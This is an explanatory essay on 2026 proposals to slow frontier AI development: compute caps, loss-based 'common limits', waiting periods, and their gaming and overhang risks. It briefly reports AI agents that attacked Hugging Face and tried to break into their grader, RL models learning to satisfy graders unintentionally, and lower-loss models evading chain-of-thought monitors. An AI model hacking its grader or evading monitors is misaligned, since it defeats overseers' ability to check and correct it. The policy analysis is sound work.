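The July FRONTIER Act includes a spending test, but a developer counts as large only if it also meets the revenue and compute tests. Safe Superintelligence has no sales, so it would not have the duties reserved for large developers under either the Act or SB 53, however much compute it used. Replacing the revenue test with one that developers meet through either high revenue or high spending would close that gap without affecting small start-ups.

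## Proposals to slow frontier development

A compute threshold determines which developers must test their models and report on them. It doesn't slow development, because a company can start on its next model as soon as it finishes its tests. In 2026, people in the industry began to ask for pacing, their term for deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei took up the phrase in a September essay that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed. Amodei's reasons were AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. He warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, since similar but milder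 incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei's plan starts by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, so that others can check the company's claims about its pace. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He notes that some of these agreements are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Companies would keep training models throughout, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one.

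### What a rule could limit

A limit on the rate of progress needs something to count, and each candidate has its own weak point:

| What the rule limits | How to measure it | Who could check | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | loss on a shared test text | an auditor who runs the model | worsen the loss artificially, or improve the model with RL |
| Compute for a training run | FLOP | the company that rents out the chips | use better methods |
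| Compute for capability research | share of chip time | evaluators who can see what each job does | relabel the research as safety or product work |
| Research on training methods | number and size of experiments | evaluators inside the company | test ideas in very small runs |
| Time between model generations | days before a new model may help build the next | evaluators with access to usage logs | improve the model in many small steps |
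| AI's share of the work on its successor | share of research that AI leads | evaluators who sample the work | have people approve each step without reading it |

Training compute is the easiest quantity to check, but capping it would stop only part of the progress. Better methods make compute roughly 2 to 3.5 times as effective each year, so a company with a fixed compute budget would still progress as if its compute had grown by that factor. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

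The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, favours a cap on the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Companies could use their other chips to serve customers or study safety. It is difficult to decide which work should count towards the cap. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some safety and product work so that companies can put the freed chips to good use and outsiders keep their access to models. They would count doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that improves capabilities. They consider jobs that need little compute negligible.

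Companies could weaken such a cap considerably by relabelling capability research as safety research. Suppose a company uses 70% of its chips for capability research and a rule cuts this to 35%. If the company passes off capability work using another 20% of its chips as safety research, it really uses 55% for capabilities, a cut of about a fifth instead of a half. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for safety and product work if they prove too hard to judge.

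Research on methods is harder to limit than compute, since a researcher can think of a better training method without using any chips. But testing whether the method works in a large model requires large experiments, so a rule could limit the size of those experiments without trying to restrict ideas.

The newest quantity on the list is AI's share of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a company subject to a limit on this share would have a reason to underestimate it. Anthropic therefore wants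 embedded evaluators to monitor such figures. In October it announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on 22 November, partly to establish loss as a measure that all developers could use to pace development. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression of text, and that loss, unlike a count of researchers or working hours, keeps its meaning however much of the development AI does.

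He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68–0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well by then, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or tested. At the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain measured, models are only months from that range.

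Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. They would also share standards for disclosure and look for flaws in the safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe. He also proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then set the next limit and milestone.

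His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and look for signs that it plans to do something forbidden. They work only if the model has to write its plans down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence suggesting that models with a lower base loss can do more work without written reasoning. A lower loss therefore makes these monitors less useful, which is a good reason to limit loss in particular until something better is available. A limit on loss would be an incomplete safeguard, because design changes can also increase a model's ability to work without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes the text through the same layers several times.

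Pachocki does not specify a test for deciding when developers have reached the milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong, doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers will have to either stay paused indefinitely or resume on weaker evidence, and commercial pressure favours resuming.

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. He pointed out that developers had already promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish safety standards. Cotra welcomed loss as a natural measure for setting limits.

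### Whether loss is a good measure

Pachocki himself names four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure is remote from tests that tell a developer what to do. It doesn't show whether a model can break into a power company's network or which safeguards it needs.
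- It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach on the test text.

A given fall in loss is a larger share of the possible improvement when the floor is higher. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

David Manheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that a limit on loss per token would treat Anthropic unfairly. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces than OpenAI's, and shorter pieces are easier to predict. Suppose two companies' models predict the same code equally well, and the first has a loss of 0.76 per token. If the second company's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens, its model's loss is 0.76/1.2, or 0.63. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but let the first carry on. A company could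 also get around the limit by switching to longer tokens, which raises the loss without making the model any worse.

OpenAI staff replied to Manheim that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Measuring loss per byte does remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues also think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all frontier companies. They see the missing floor and the distance from practical tests as problems for deciding when to slow down, but neither worries them much because they think companies should slow down now.

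The omission of later training is more serious, and it is the first of three drawbacks in Kaplan's reply of 4 December. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he points to Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. A limit on loss can even stop the weaker of two models while allowing the stronger. If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, they could not have trained GPT-4.5, with a loss of about 0.876 and a score of 137, but they could have trained o3, with a loss of about 0.902 and a score of 149.

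The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company can change the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards RL, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. An RL-trained model gets its reward from a grader, so it may learn to satisfy the grader in ways nobody intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the system that graded them. According to Lorica, Kaplan also said that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better training methods.

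The third drawback is that a limit on loss could leave developers with models that are more inclined to cheat, but those models could also be easier to monitor. Much of the gain from RL comes from long written reasoning, which a monitor can read, while models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead of using a single limit: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. The proposal answers a complaint by Mowshowitz, who had written four days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Several measures are harder to game than one, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. The strictest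 measure would decide the pace if any one of them could halt development, while the most lenient would decide it if a company had to stop only after exceeding them all.

If Ivanov's result for open-weight models also holds at the closed frontier, a limit on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress. The statistical range is 35% to 75% of the usual speed. The actual slowdown might well be smaller, because companies would move staff and chips from pretraining to RL.

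### Gaming the limit

A company can make a model's loss as high as it likes without making the model less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. People could get used to the missing letter, but the model's loss would be infinite, because it gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

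A less obvious trick would be to train a model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless symbol, which the company discards when it runs the model for customers. Each correct token then gets 90% of the probability it had before. This adds 0.105 (−ln 0.9) to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.65 would appear to have a loss of 0.755. At the 2026 pace of progress, the trick would hide eight months' worth.

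An auditor with full access would probably catch a company hiding its model's abilities. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability. They are less sure about changes with a legitimate purpose. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and its next-token loss would no longer be comparable with earlier losses. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that was cheating. Manheim accepts that a company could easily sabotage the score deliberately, but thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most alternatives.

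### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused compute, methods or abilities that builds up under a limit and allows a sudden jump when the limit ends. Under a limit on loss, the stock is mainly methods, because researchers keep finding better ways to train that the company can't yet use in a full-sized model.

Suppose capabilities normally grow by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a limit halves this growth for 12 months, and companies then take four months to use everything they have learned. After 12 months, capabilities have risen by 7 points instead of 14. By month 16 they are back on the old trend, with a total gain of about 19 points. During those last four months they grow by 35 points a year, two and a half times the usual rate.

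Whether the limit was worthwhile depends on how much models must improve before they become dangerous. If they become dangerous after a gain of 10 points, the limit delays this by more than four months, from month 9 to month 13. If they become dangerous after 25 points, the date is the same with or without the limit, but with it, progress is very fast shortly before that date. People can still use the slower year to prepare, for example by improving alignment methods with the models they have.

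Larsen and colleagues also warn that somebody could leak or steal the stored methods, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up with the old trend very quickly. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole the methods, American developers would probably abandon the limit at once.

Almost every way of slowing AI leaves companies with something in reserve that they can use when the restriction ends. After a cap on research compute, a company can return its chips to capability research. During a waiting period, a company holds finished models that it has not yet used for research. A limit on loss would leave somewhat less in reserve than a limit on all capabilities, because companies could still improve their models with RL.

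That freedom also makes the slowdown less durable. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce an AI that does research as well as the best human researchers. Such a system could probably build still smarter ones despite a limit on loss.

Even so, they conclude that the limit would help. They think an overhang does net harm only if the later speedup outweighs the time gained earlier, and that companies could avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually. They also think outsiders would notice the worst gaming, and that companies could then improve the standard. They accept that the proposal is incomplete, but see this as a reason to add other limits, unless a limit on loss would crowd those out. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, but Pachocki's essay does not name one. They would like the proposal much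 more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

This conclusion seems right if companies see the limit as a first step. But it would be a mistake for them to adopt the limit and then tell legislators that they had dealt with the problem of speed.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Amodei followed his September essay with an outline for legislation. Its five principles cover risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable, but only through a defined procedure.

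Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI. Amodei thinks much of it is harmless, since companies have used AI for years to write data filters and speed up the arithmetic on their chips. He objects to the full version, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

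The AI Futures Project tests such proposals by simulating AI progress with and without them and comparing when AI reaches a given ability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a wait of 60–90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is presumably longer because the company has to wait again with each new model. Both estimates are medians with a wide spread, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027.

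They also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of models to its researchers, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them met that threshold. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed the full wait.

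Lifland supports the proposed assessments, tests and evaluators and would make the wait longer. He expects the power to block models to cause more trouble, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about whether a particular model is too dangerous. He would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. To slow development, he would rely mainly on a cap on research compute, which doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is.

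Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, the charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier. Assessments and audits do favour large companies, but the waiting period affects the leading company most. A rival six months behind can wait 90 days with each of its own models, or build its next one with help from an older public model whose waiting period is over.

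### Why a six-week delay gains two or three days

The essay also announced that Anthropic would start by delaying pretraining for at least six weeks and trialing a 14-day wait before a new model helps with capabilities research. The pretraining delay runs to January and is meant to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

In the AI Futures Project's simulation, the training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic postpones a single large run but continues its research. Its staff can still run smaller experiments and improve the recipe, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the same run would have in November. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. Two to three days is about 6% of the 42-day delay, equivalent to research continuing throughout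 at a slightly slower pace. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities would be put off.

The 14-day wait could matter more, though it sounds like the smaller concession. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four. It would also give the company practice with a method that legislators could later extend to all developers.

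These estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Six weeks may be worth far more than three days if Anthropic uses them for security work that would otherwise have come after the training run, but the simulation doesn't show whether Anthropic will use them that way.

### A pause or a slower race

Some people think all of this is too little. Manheim would first stop all training until developers have agreed on rules, because the risk is high and nobody knows how large it is. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two governments could then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down as well.

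Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and because a pause would delay AI's benefits. He believes companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland notes that the November essay seldom mentions international coordination, and infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland expects safe superintelligence to take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

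The size of that lead, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average, is also a problem for Amodei. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But if Chinese developers kept their present pace, an American slowdown could delay any given capability by at most seven months, because China would then reach it anyway. To gain a year or two, the United States would have to slow China down or reach an agreement with it.

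Amodei proposes both export controls on chips and talks on safety. Chinese developers also train on the output of American models, so a slower American frontier would slow them somewhat. This makes a year's delay more plausible than it would seem from the seven-month American lead alone, but the delay depends on effective export controls and on American companies keeping their methods secret. Secrecy matters more under a limit that lets unused methods accumulate.

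Under Lifland's plan, pausing first might persuade China that an agreement is possible, or it might give Chinese companies time to catch up during prolonged talks. Countries would also need a way to detect secret training, and Amodei names verification as one of the main difficulties in any agreement with an authoritarian government. So far the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it doesn't limit what either country may train.
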